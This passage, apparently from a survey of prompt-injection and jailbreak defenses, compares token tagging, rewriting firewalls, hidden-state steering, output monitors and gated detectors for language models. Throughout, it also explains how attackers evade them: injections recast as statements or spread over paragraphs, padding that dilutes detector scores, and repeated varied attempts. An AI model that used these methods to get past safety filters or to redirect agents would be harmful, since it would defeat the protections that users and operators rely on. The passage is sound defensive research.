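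They have no similar remedy for commands recast as statements and acknowledge this as a limitation. No simple program can generate all the statements that would have the same effect on an agent as a command, and even with such statements, someone would have to decide which tokens to label. The single success in 360 shows that this evasion was rare among these attackers, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it to many inboxes.

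### What a token label can express

Under the labeling instructions, GPT-4 was to mark declarative sentences too if they were meant to make an assistant act. The email that got through mentioned the agent, so a better tagger might have caught part of it. But some statements would get past even a tagger that had learned its labels perfectly.

Take a group of tokens that look alike to the tagger, and let q be the fraction of them with the label 1. The score that minimizes the training loss for the group is

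p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

With the weights described above, p exceeds 0.5 only when q exceeds the share of instruction tokens in the training data as a whole. Suppose that share is 10%, and that official-sounding statements are disguised instructions 5% of the time. Then p for their tokens is 0.45/1.40, or about 0.32. A tagger with a threshold of 0.5 tags none of them, which is correct 95% of the time. An attacker can exploit this by phrasing an instruction in a way that is nearly always innocent.

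A label also belongs to a single token, while an instruction can be implied by a passage. Suppose the sender of the marmalade email replaces the planted sentence with three statements in different paragraphs. One describes a company custom for writing summaries, another mentions marmalade, and a third connects the two. None of them tells anybody to do anything, and each could appear in an honest email. If the labeler marks all three, the tagger learns to delete ordinary remarks about office customs. If the labeler marks none, the tagger learns to miss the attack. And if the statements are more than 512 tokens apart, the tagger never processes them together. (Some harmful requests have no removable harmful part at all.)

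CommandSans does not remove instructions addressed to people, which creates a similar gap. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, lists such instructions among the ways to evade a filter, because a model may carry them out anyway.

Other ways of defining the target also have limits. For Rennervate, Zhong and colleagues planted the injections themselves and labeled each token by whether it fell inside the planted text. These labels didn't require anyone to judge what counted as an instruction, and they could cover statements just as well. But the injections were built from 100 simple, explicit requests, so the training data contains few subtler ones. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a sanitizer with fixed rules, one of which removes claims that a payee's account has changed. This rule is sensible for an agent that pays bills, but a designer has to anticipate each kind of statement that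 needs removing.

Large models also seem to recognize injected commands more readily than injected statements. *ClawSafety* (2026) provides weak evidence for this by comparing just three injections on similar web pages, all aimed at an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent recognized the two phrased as commands but acted on the one that merely reported a discrepancy.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. Its attacker is a language model that revises an injection over six rounds, with each version's success rate as its only feedback. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a classifier that filters out injections, from 0% to 28.0%. The rate was 17.3% when the user specified the whole task and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document required, such as the items on a to-do list. Ma and colleagues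 explain that in the second case an injection can pass as ordinary data and needn't look like an instruction.

### Asking a language model to rewrite the text

A language model that rewrites the text can consider the user's request, judge a passage as a whole and restate the facts without the instruction, instead of only keeping or deleting each token. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a defense, called a firewall, which uses an ordinary model and a prompt. The firewall receives the user's task and a tool's output, and returns the output with anything suspicious removed. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 0%, while task completion without an attack fell from 83.0% to 74.1%.

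Wang and colleagues trained DataFilter, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that reads the user's request and copies out the data without the injection. With the filter in place, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded at most 1.2% of the time, and task completion fell by only two points. Early versions sometimes deleted the injection and then invented a continuation of the text, so the training data includes documents that break off abruptly to teach the model to stop where the original stops.

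Rewriting can damage text in ways that are hard to notice. Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* that some agents failed the user's task when a polite request to pay an amount was reworded as a remark that payment was possible. Their system, SIC, mainly replaces instructions with placeholders.

Walter and colleagues add a harmless dummy instruction to the text before the rewrite, to catch a rewriting model that obeys the text it is cleaning. If the dummy instruction is still there afterward, the rewrite has failed and the agent halts. The agent also halts if a second check finds any remaining instruction, so their defense, SIC, combines selective editing with blocking.

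SIC stopped every standard attack, but an adaptive search succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 75% against an undefended agent. Many of the successful injections contained no commands. Some described a workflow as part of a test, some imitated official notices, and others reported a fault that the agent seemed to need to fix. Walter and colleagues conclude that a detector working on small pieces of text misses connections between sentences. Rewriting gives the defense more ways to change a passage, but the defense still has to recognize that the passage is dangerous.

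Longer professional documents are even harder to defend. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tests injections disguised in the vocabulary of real financial filings, regulations and medical abstracts. Paraphrasing every document barely changed the attack success rate, from 25.4% to 24.6%, but reduced the share of tasks completed from 91.8% to 82.8%. Pai's more careful system, which scores each sentence, extracts the facts and checks that they survive the rewrite, lowered the attack success rate to 15.6%, but this improvement was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Pai also suspects that CommandSans might mistake legal terms such as "shall" for instructions, but has not tested this.

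### Benchmarks that cannot tell the defenses apart

Bhagwatkar and colleagues question their own perfect score, arguing that the standard attacks are so weak and rigidly formatted that a simple defense can stop them all. They illustrate this by comparing the firewall with PromptArmor, which asks a model to identify injections and then deletes the matching text. PromptArmor's published attack success rate on AgentDojo is 0.47%, so it looks about as good as the firewall.

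They then attacked both systems in three stages on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. The first stage used a standard attack. The second disguised the injection as trustworthy background information, sometimes beside an obvious decoy. In the third, a language model revised the injection up to ten times with knowledge of the defense. The attacks' combined success rate was 75.5% against PromptArmor and 30.0% against the firewall. Most of PromptArmor's failures came in the second stage, whereas the firewall failed more often in the third.

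Some benchmarks also measure the wrong thing. Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has chosen, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its tools freely, the attack success rate without a defense fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection overwrites information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't complete the task. InjecAgent doesn't measure usefulness at all.

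CommandSans was tested on all three of these benchmarks, but not every flaw affects its results. On Agent Security Bench, Das and colleagues counted an attack as successful if part of the injection survived the cleaning, so the forced tools could not inflate the success rate. The weakness of the benchmarks' attacks matters more. When Wang and colleagues ran an adaptive search against DataFilter on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 83%, barely better than the 93% they measured for PromptArmor. None of these adaptive tests included CommandSans, so the study with 360 emails is still the best evidence of how it handles a determined attacker.

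## Acting on hidden states and on tokens as they are generated

CommandSans tags text before the protected model reads any of it. A selector can instead use the protected model's own hidden states. These also reflect earlier text, so the selector can detect a dangerous meaning that comes from several words together. The defense can also intervene more gently than by deleting text, for example by hiding a token for a few layers or pushing a hidden state toward refusal. Like Rennervate, these defenses need access to the model's internals.

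### Removing tokens for a few layers

Some models accept images as well as text. An encoder turns the image into tokens, which pass through the same layers as the text tokens. Attackers can exploit this, because a model that refuses a typed request may comply when the same request appears as writing in an image.

In *SafePTR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where such attacks take effect. They removed the hidden states of the image, or of the text if it carried the attack, from a few consecutive layers at a time. Removing them from two to four early-middle layers cut the attack success rate from 67.3% to 4.2%, while removing them from later layers had little effect.

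Their defense, SafePTR, acts on two of the vulnerable layers. It compares each token with a short safety instruction that tells the model to answer safely and to apologize if the content is harmful. If hᵢ is the hidden state of token i and r represents the instruction at the same layer, the token's score is

sᵢ = 1 − cos(hᵢ, r)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A token's score is one minus its cosine, so a token with a cosine of 0.2 scores 0.8 and looks more suspicious than one with a cosine of 0.7, which scores 0.3. SafePTR removes the highest-scoring 10% of image tokens and the highest-scoring 10% of text tokens. It ranks the two kinds separately because they typically lie at different distances from the instruction.

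The remaining tokens pass through the two layers without attending to the removed ones, while a parallel copy runs through the same layers with nothing removed. SafePTR then inserts the missing hidden states from the copy at their original positions, so that later layers can use them to answer the question.

The table shows how the results on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, change with the share of tokens removed. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are collections of image-based attacks, and MM-Vet measures how useful the model is on ordinary tasks.

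| Tokens removed | Attack success, FigStep | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% | 52.3% | 30.3 |
| 2.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% | 32.1 |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 31.8 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 32.3 |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.1 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.6 |

Chen and colleagues say that less than 1% of tokens cause the unsafe behavior. That figure comes from counting the tokens whose score exceeded a threshold, which made up 0.62% of the input for LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench. But removing the top 2.5% should normally eliminate all of those tokens, and attacks still succeeded about 40% of the time. The harm may well be concentrated in a minority of tokens, but that minority seems to be larger than they suggest.

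The model also stays useful when the selection is crude. Removing 40% of the tokens barely changed the MM-Vet score, though it lowered the score on MME, another test of usefulness, by about 7%. When Chen and colleagues removed 10% of the tokens and skipped the restoration, the MM-Vet score fell to 24.5. Restoration therefore seems to protect ordinary answers more than precise selection does, much as mild shrinking protects them in Token Highlighter.

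### Steering, and deciding when to steer

Steering changes a hidden state without removing the token. The defense adds a vector v to it:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. To find v, researchers usually average the hidden states for examples of wanted behavior, then subtract the average for examples of unwanted behavior. If the hidden states at some layer average (1, 3) for polite replies and (2, 1) for rude ones, then v = (−1, 2). With α = 0.5, steering moves a hidden state of (2, 1) to (1.5, 2), halfway to the polite average.

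Plain steering applies this push at every token, which can make the model less fluent and less accurate. Conditional steering multiplies the push by a gate g(h) between 0 and 1:

h′ = h + α g(h) v

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, describe two existing gates. CAST sets g to 1 if the hidden state is sufficiently aligned with a chosen direction and to 0 otherwise. DSAS uses a probe, so a stronger sign of unwanted behavior produces a stronger push. (A per-prompt gate would steer either everything or nothing.)

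A gate leaves harmless text alone only to the extent that it can recognize harmful text. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared CAST with other defenses against seven kinds of jailbreak. On all three main models, CAST stopped none of the cipher attacks, in which the user encodes the request. The results don't show whether the gate stayed closed or the push was too weak. A closed gate would be unsurprising, because an encoded request may produce hidden states unlike those of the harmful prompts used to define the gate.

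### Choosing which neurons to steer

GAPS selects both when to steer and which coordinates of the hidden state to push, while CAST and DSAS select only when to steer and then push the whole state. Fereidouni and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, and a neuron must pass two tests to be selected.

The separability test identifies neurons that carry information about the unwanted behavior. It uses the AUROC, the probability that a random unwanted example gives the neuron a higher value than a random wanted example does. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the neuron is uninformative. GAPS keeps a neuron only if

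|AUROC − 0.5| > 7σ₀, where σ₀ = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of unwanted and wanted examples, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the AUROC for an uninformative neuron. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is about 0.015, so the AUROC has to be below 0.39 or above 0.61. This test runs once, before the model goes into use.

The posterior test checks at every token whether the neuron is expressing the unwanted behavior. GAPS fits one bell curve to the neuron's values on unwanted examples and another to its values on wanted ones. It steers the neuron only if the current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. Suppose the unwanted curve has a mean of 2, the wanted curve has a mean of 0, and both have the same width. A value of 1.6 is closer to the unwanted mean, so GAPS pushes it down. It leaves a value of 0.3 alone, because lowering it further would disturb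 the model for no benefit.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They chose the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity (how poorly the model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering a knowledge score by more than 3%. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together. The posterior test alone brought the rate to 1.26% and the separability test alone to 2.06%.

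The 0.48% figure is somewhat optimistic, because Fereidouni and colleagues chose the multiplier of 7 after trying several values on this same task and model. But the choice made little difference, since the other values gave rates between 0.40% and 0.70%. The gain was smaller on Qwen-3 1.7B, where adding GAPS to DSAS lowered toxicity from 4.06% to 2.32%. Nobody tried to evade GAPS in these experiments, so they don't show whether it would stop a jailbreak.

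### Undoing what a jailbreak changes

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) look for steering directions by comparing the same request with and without a jailbreak around it. Their method, CC-Delta, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers called features, only a few of which are active for any one token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a distinct concept, so a defense can adjust one concept without disturbing others.

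Suppose a user asks for the secret sauce recipe. A certain feature averages 3.0 over the request's tokens when it stands alone, but 0.5 over the same words inside a role-play template. The template has lowered the feature's average by 2.5, which may partly explain why the model no longer refuses.

Assogba and colleagues measured such differences for every feature across 2,020 pairs of prompts. They discarded features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflected the style of the templates. They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the median difference is reliably above or below zero, and corrected for the fact that they were testing tens of thousands of features. They ranked the survivors by

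R = |median difference| / standard deviation of the differences

and steered the top n. In the example, CC-Delta would push the feature back up toward 3.0, making the model's representation of the request more like the one that leads to a refusal. Effective defense often required steering tens or hundreds of features.

CC-Delta does all its selecting in advance. Assogba and colleagues point out that once n and the strength are fixed, the procedure adds the same vector to the hidden state of every token. An attacker therefore can't prevent the intervention by avoiding a trigger, but harmless prompts are altered in the same way as harmful ones. The model became worse at following instructions roughly in proportion to how much safer it became, although it usually kept its general knowledge.

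The careful selection seems worthwhile. CC-Delta gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than ordinary steering on all four models tested. The trade-off worsened when Assogba and colleagues averaged over whole prompts instead of matching the tokens of the request, and also when they skipped the statistical tests.

### Reversing a layer's update

TERM steers without a predefined direction. Each layer changes a hidden state by some amount, its update, and TERM scales that update up to the point of reversing it. The evidence it uses is attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention. For attention weights p₁, …, p_K over K tokens, the entropy is

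H = −(1 / log K) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

It is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token gets an equal share. TERM computes a baseline from the end of the prompt, H_base, and compares it with the entropy over the most recent tokens, Hₜ:

ΔHₜ = Hₜ − H_base − δ

The margin δ discounts small increases. TERM rescales this difference according to how large recent differences have been, converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and keeps a running average Cₜ. The layer's output is then

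h′ = h_in + ωₜ (h_out − h_in), where ωₜ = 1 − βCₜ, with a lower limit of −1

and β sets the sensitivity. If the layer would have moved a coordinate from 4 to 6, an ω of 0.25 moves it only to 4.5, and an ω of −0.5 moves it the other way, to 3. TERM applies this to the last few tokens, eight in the best configuration. It selects them because they are recent, and the entropy determines how strongly to intervene.

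On Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 61.9% to 3.0%, and over-refusal fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. The results varied widely between models, and on Qwen3-8B the attack success rate fell only from 33.3% to 31.6%.

Dang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When TERM could shrink updates but not reverse them, attacks on Llama succeeded 58.3% of the time, so damping the layer alone achieves almost nothing. Without the baseline, over-refusal rose to 77.8%. Oddly, it made no difference whether the baseline came from the last 2 tokens of the prompt or the last 256. The method works well on some models, but the reason is less clear than the formulas make it seem. They caution that harmless writing can also raise the entropy, so the signal is not a label of harmfulness.

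### Checking tokens as the model writes them

An attacker can disguise a request, but a useful answer usually has to contain the harmful material in some form. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this from the hidden states of several models. The hidden states for jailbreak prompts lay between those for harmless and malicious instructions, often overlapping with the harmless ones. As the model answered, its hidden states moved toward the malicious ones. This happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

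*Feature-Aware Malicious Output Detection and Mitigation* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes FMM, a defense that runs a small classifier on the layer-15 hidden state of every token in the answer as it is generated. If the classifier flags the state as malicious, the model generates the token again while FMM adds a refusal vector at layers 12 to 15. This vector is the average difference between the hidden states of requests the model refuses and those it answers.

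In the most effective attack that Dong and colleagues tried, the prompt includes harmful text from a less robust model and asks the protected model to continue it. With FMM, Qwen2 answered 18.5% of these prompts, down from 72.5%, and Llama 2 answered 21.0%, down from 62.1%. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

Dong and colleagues found that steering only the first malicious token had no significant effect, so FMM has to keep detecting and steering throughout the answer. This is a drawback for a per-token gate, because an attacker may not need to hide every harmful token. Hiding enough of them could leave too little steering to cause a refusal.

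An earlier system, *HIDDENGUARD* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024), redacts harmful tokens and lets the answer continue. Two detectors must agree before it redacts a token. One scores the whole context so far and turns on redaction mode if the score is high enough. The other, called the router, scores each new token together with its neighbors. In redaction mode, the user sees a placeholder instead of any token the router flags.

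The model keeps the original token in its context, so it continues to write fluently. An answer about the secret sauce might keep its general advice on simmering and lose only the names of the ingredients. But the model still generates the harmful answer, so safety depends on the redaction. The router caught about 87% of the harmful content on the stricter of two scoring rules, and a reader may be able to guess some of the redacted words from the surrounding text.

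On Llama-3-8B, HiddenGuard lowered attack success rates from 11.6–40.0% to 0.9–6.8%. On Mistral-7B with HiddenGuard, harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded more often (15.2%) than any of the four jailbreak methods (2.1–6.4%). Perhaps the jailbreaks' unusual wording made the context detector more likely to fire, in which case a plainer attack would do better.

Mei and colleagues argue that no combination of separate token scores can capture whether a sentence is harmful, so they added the context detector. They state this limit formally but don't prove it. It seems too strong for scores based on hidden states, which already reflect earlier text, but it is a fair concern about selectors that look at each word in isolation.

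### Waiting for the risk to persist

A single suspicious token is weak evidence, since harmless answers also contain alarming words. TrajGuard therefore intervenes only when the risk stays high over several tokens. Before deployment, Liu and colleagues choose the eight layers that best distinguish jailbreaks. At each layer they fit one multidimensional bell curve to hidden states from 8,000 harmless instructions and another to hidden states from 10,000 malicious ones. The distance from a hidden state h to a curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ is

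d(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This distance counts a deviation as large if it is unusual for that curve. The defense then follows the same procedure for each new token t:

1. At each chosen layer, compute the risk r = d_harmless(h) − d_malicious(h). It is positive when h is closer to the malicious curve.
2. At each layer, average the risk over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values. Then average the results over the eight layers to get r̄ₜ.
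3. Update a running score: pₜ = αr̄ₜ + (1 − α)pₜ₋₁.
4. If p has been at or above a threshold γ for three tokens in a row, pause. Otherwise, generate the next token.
5. After a pause, give the prompt and the partial answer to a judge, a language model that replies "safe" or "unsafe". If the reply is "unsafe", end the answer. If it is "safe", reset p to its starting value and continue.

With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and a running score that starts at 0, r̄ values of 0.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0 give running scores of 0.20, 0.90, 1.45, 1.73 and 1.86. The third, fourth and fifth scores are above the threshold, so the defense pauses generation after the fifth token. If r̄ had dropped to 0.2 after the third token, the next score would have been 0.83, and the model would have continued without a pause.

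Across four models and 12 kinds of jailbreak, TrajGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%. It usually stopped an attack within 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 when the attack wrapped the request in nested fiction. A service that displays each token immediately would show the user those tokens before TrajGuard stopped the attack.

Without the judge, the share of harmless requests that TrajGuard wrongly blocked rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system. The judge is slow, but because of the monitoring it rarely has to run. On Vicuna-7B, the system called it 0.06 times per ordinary request and 0.47 times per request that merely sounded dangerous.

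In the main tests, the protected model acted as its own judge, which was a weakness. On Mistral-7B, cipher attacks and the nested-fiction attack each succeeded 19% of the time. When Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a specialized one they had trained on other examples of these two attacks, the rates fell to 10% for ciphers and 6% for nested fiction. Since only the judge had changed, many of the original failures must have been attacks that the monitor flagged but the judge dismissed.

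### What an informed attacker could exploit

These defenses have had little testing against attackers who know how they select where to intervene. The main experiments on SafePTR, FMM and HiddenGuard used standard attacks that did not target the selector. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on TERM to future work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could optimize a prompt to keep the answer's hidden states away from the malicious region, and they call this an open challenge.

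Assogba and colleagues came closest to an adaptive test when they attacked CC-Delta with PAIR, allowing up to twenty rounds of revision. CC-Delta again did better than ordinary steering. But PAIR doesn't use the features or the steering vector, and a defense can withstand PAIR and still fail against another adaptive attack, as PISanitizer did.

An attacker who knows how these defenses work might exploit their designs. SafePTR removes a fixed 10% of tokens, so harmless but unusual tokens could use up the quota. Chen and colleagues noticed that several background parts of a violent image already scored highly. SafePTR also restores the suspicious tokens after two layers, on the assumption that they can do little damage by then. This held for the attacks studied, but an attacker could search for one that takes effect later. TERM compares the model's attention with a baseline from the prompt,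 which the attacker writes in a jailbreak and so might be able to manipulate.

CC-Delta can learn only from jailbreaks that contain the original request word for word, because it has to match the request's tokens. Its features still helped against attacks that reword the request, but it is less certain that they would help against attacks that split the request into parts.

FMM and TrajGuard both use prompts to learn how to detect danger, then check answers for it. Liu and colleagues left harmful answers out of their reference data because models often refuse to produce them. They expect to need new reference data for specialized fields such as medicine and law, where a dangerous answer may not resemble a malicious instruction. An attacker could also try to dilute the harmful material so that the measured risk never stays high for long, or ask a series of questions whose answers are each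 harmless on their own.

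## What a gate saves and what it lets through

A gate leaves most harmless text alone but misses some attacks. The loss of protection depends on how often the detector misses attacks and how often those attacks succeed.

### The accounting identity

Let m be the share of attacks that the gate misses, s₀ the success rate of the missed attacks, and s₁ the success rate of the caught ones. The attack success rate is then the same sum as for any selective defense:

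ASR = m·s₀ + (1 − m)·s₁

If the gate misses 20% of attacks, 60% of the missed attacks succeed, and 5% of the caught ones succeed, the overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16%. A perfect intervention would reduce s₁, the success rate of caught attacks, to zero, but the overall rate would still be m·s₀, or 12%. A gate that gives a fixed refusal whenever it fires already achieves this rate, so a more sophisticated intervention can't stop more attacks. It might, however, do less harm when the gate fires by mistake.

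The identity also shows how much gating raises the attack success rate compared with running the same intervention on every prompt. Let u be the attack success rate on the missed prompts if the intervention ran on them too. Attacks on the always-on defense then succeed at a rate of m·u + (1 − m)·s₁, so the gate raises the rate by m·(s₀ − u). If u is 10% in the example, the always-on defense lets 6% of attacks succeed, and the gate adds 10 percentage points.

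An attacker who knows about the gate will try to raise m without lowering s₀ too far, which sometimes takes little disguise. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that ProtectAI-v2, an injection detector, gave innocently worded hijacking instructions an average attack probability of 0.523 alone but only 0.070 inside a harmless document. Neutral padding raised the score, so the drop came from the coherent surrounding text, not the extra length. A miss rate measured on isolated attacks can therefore be much too low.

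The experiments below use gates that make one decision per prompt. A per-token gate has more than two possible outcomes, because the selector may catch all, some or none of an attack's tokens. If C is the set it catches, the identity becomes

ASR = Σ P(C) · s(C)

where the sum runs over every possible set C. The term for the empty set is the same floor as before. The other terms are harder to predict, because catching part of an attack was often enough for CommandSans but not for FMM. The floor therefore carries over to per-token gates, but a miss rate measured for whole prompts doesn't.

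### A gate that its designers removed

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) built and then abandoned a gated defense, which they describe in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. A classifier scored each incoming prompt. The system paraphrased flagged prompts and put them between delimiters that marked the text as data. Other prompts went straight to the model so that the defense would not burden ordinary users.

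In a test of the system on 300 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, a standard collection, the classifier cleared 116 as safe, a miss rate of 38.7%. Those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks.

These figures are enough to estimate s₀ and s₁, but Bayoumi and colleagues tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and don't say which one the 73% refers to. The 73% is consistent with the overall success rates of both, so the table gives estimates for each.

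| | If the 73% refers to Qwen | If it refers to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 300 | 79 (26.3%) | 44 (14.7%) |
| Successes among the 116 missed | 58, so s₀ ≈ 50% | 32, so s₀ ≈ 28% |
| Successes among the 184 flagged | 21, so s₁ ≈ 11% | 12, so s₁ ≈ 7% |
| Floor, m·s₀ | 19.3% | 10.7% |

In both cases, most of the remaining risk comes from the missed prompts. Putting delimiters around every prompt, with no gate, gave attack success rates of 20.3% on Qwen and 7.0% on Llama. Even a perfect intervention behind this gate would have done only about as well as that simple defense on Qwen, and worse on Llama.

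The missed prompts also seem to have been unusually dangerous. With no defense, 34.0% of the 300 attacks succeeded on Qwen, compared with an estimated 50% of the prompts that the classifier cleared. Multiplying the miss rate by 34.0% would have predicted a floor of only 13.1%. A likely explanation is that innocent-sounding wording makes the classifier less likely to flag a request and the model less likely to refuse it. A designer who assumes that the gate's misses are typical attacks will therefore underestimate the risk.

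Bayoumi and colleagues dropped the gate because the attacks it missed limited how well the whole defense could work. Their replacement puts delimiters around every prompt and adds a reminder to behave safely. The model then rereads its own response without the attacker's prompt and replaces it with a refusal if the response looks harmful. This defense cut the static attack success rate to 9.7% on Qwen and 4.0% on Llama.

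Removing the gate doesn't explain all of that improvement, because the new design also hardens prompts differently and checks the output. Without the output check, the attack success rates were 18.3% and 6.0%, compared with 26.3% and 14.7% for the gated version. This comparison is fairer but still inexact, and it suggests that hardening every prompt lowered the rate by about eight percentage points on each model.

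Hardening every prompt and checking the output raised the false-refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The output check caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, so most came from hardening every prompt, which the gate was meant to avoid. The comparison leaves out the gated design, so it's unclear how many false refusals the gate would have prevented.

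A gate's value depends partly on how rare attacks are. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, that an always-on defense refuses an extra 10% of harmless requests, and that gating it lets an extra 8% of attacks succeed. Over 100,000 requests, the gate would prevent 9,990 false refusals and let 8 more attacks succeed. That is a good trade if the attackers want a trade secret, but probably a bad one if they want help building a weapon. The saving would be smaller in real traffic, because few ordinary requests sound as dangerous as the test prompts.

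### Trying again

The figure of eight extra successes also assumes that each attacker tries once. When Bayoumi and colleagues let a language model rewrite its attack up to ten times per behavior, the success rate against the layered defense rose from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama. They did not run this attacker against the gated version. The layered defense had no input gate to evade, but its output check is a gate on responses and can miss harmful ones.

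Most of the rise on Qwen came from repetition. In a sample of 100 behaviors, the static attack succeeded on 11, the adaptive attacker on 48, and an attacker who never saw the model's replies on 41.

Repetition also helps an attacker get past a gate. If the gate misses each attempt independently with probability m, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If attempts are independent and m = 5%, ten attempts give the attacker a 40% chance of at least one success. Assuming independence is usually too pessimistic, because some requests are much easier to catch than others however often the attacker tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier gate on Gemma-2-9B that stopped 95.6% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts per behavior would be expected to succeed on almost all of the 100 behaviors,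 but the attacker succeeded on 10.

The attempts also have to differ. In another of their experiments, on Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker who resent the same prompt got past a classifier gate on 13 of 100 behaviors. Varying the prompt's surface form while keeping its basic disguise raised this to 57. Variation helps because a fixed classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, so each new version is another chance for it to miss.

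### The same steering with and without a detector

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compares gated and always-on versions of one intervention. The main test model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state updated at each token instead of using attention. In the gated version, a linear probe reads the model's activations for the prompt. If the probe indicates harm, the system adds a refusal direction to the activations throughout the response. The always-on version skips the probe and steers every response.

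| Defense | Dictated opening | Role-play | Fiction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Steering every prompt | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Steering flagged prompts | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

The attack success rates for three kinds of jailbreak, shown in the first three columns of results, are identical with and without the gate. This is because the detector fired on the attacks, which makes m zero and removes the first term of the identity. In this best case for gating, the gate prevented a 74-point rise in over-refusal without reducing protection.

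The 12.0% figure is flattering, though, because Bosco and Srinivasan measured over-refusal on the same kind of harmless prompts that they had used to train the detector. They also tried a harder set from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and the detector wrongly fired on 21% of them. False alarms follow an identity of their own:

over-refusal = (1 − f)·r₀ + f·r₁

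where f is the false-alarm rate, r₀ is the refusal rate when the gate stays shut, and r₁ is the refusal rate when it fires. Bosco and Srinivasan also tested a fixed refusal with the same detector, so that r₁ was 100%. Over-refusal was then 47.5%, of which 21 points came from false alarms and the other 26.5 from the model's own refusals. Steering produced a refusal on 94% of the false alarms, which should give 26.5 + 0.94 × 21 = 46.2%. The measured rate was 46.3%.

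Steering caused about one point less over-refusal, and both methods stopped all the attacks in that comparison. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that their gate only matches the fixed refusal, and they present the steering mainly as evidence of where a model represents refusal.

The fixed refusal may be the better choice for long responses. The main tests stopped after 64 tokens. At 256 tokens, the attack success rate for dictated openings rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, and only 10.5% of the steered responses were still coherent. No tested steering strength both stopped attacks and kept long responses readable.

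The detector makes a single decision for each prompt. If it judged every token instead, it would fire again and again during the response to a flagged prompt, because it rates those later tokens as harmful too, and the repeated steering would drive every such response toward refusal. Increasing the steering at individual tokens when a response turned harmful produced degenerate text. FMM, however, needs repeated steering to have any effect, so the right amount seems to depend on the model and on the strength of each push.

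### Attacking the detector

One of the adaptive tests illustrates the identity. The detector's score is an average over the prompt, so the attacker appends harmless sentences to a harmful prompt to lower it. With the original threshold, the detector soon began to miss attacks. The last column below gives the identity's prediction. It assumes that 95% of missed attacks succeed, which was the success rate without the defense in a related test, and that 2.5% of caught attacks succeed.

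| Sentences added | Detector fires | Measured attack success | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 81% | 19.0% | 20% |
| 6 | 30% | 67.0% | 67% |
| 8 | 6% | 90.0% | 89% |

The steering was the same throughout, and almost all of the change in attack success came from the rising miss rate. Bosco and Srinivasan then recalibrated the threshold so that the detector fired on 1% of harmless prompts. With that threshold, it fired on every attack, even with 256 added sentences. Adding more text stopped helping the attacker because the average score approached that of the added sentences, which was above the new threshold. They note that text crafted to score lower might still get through.

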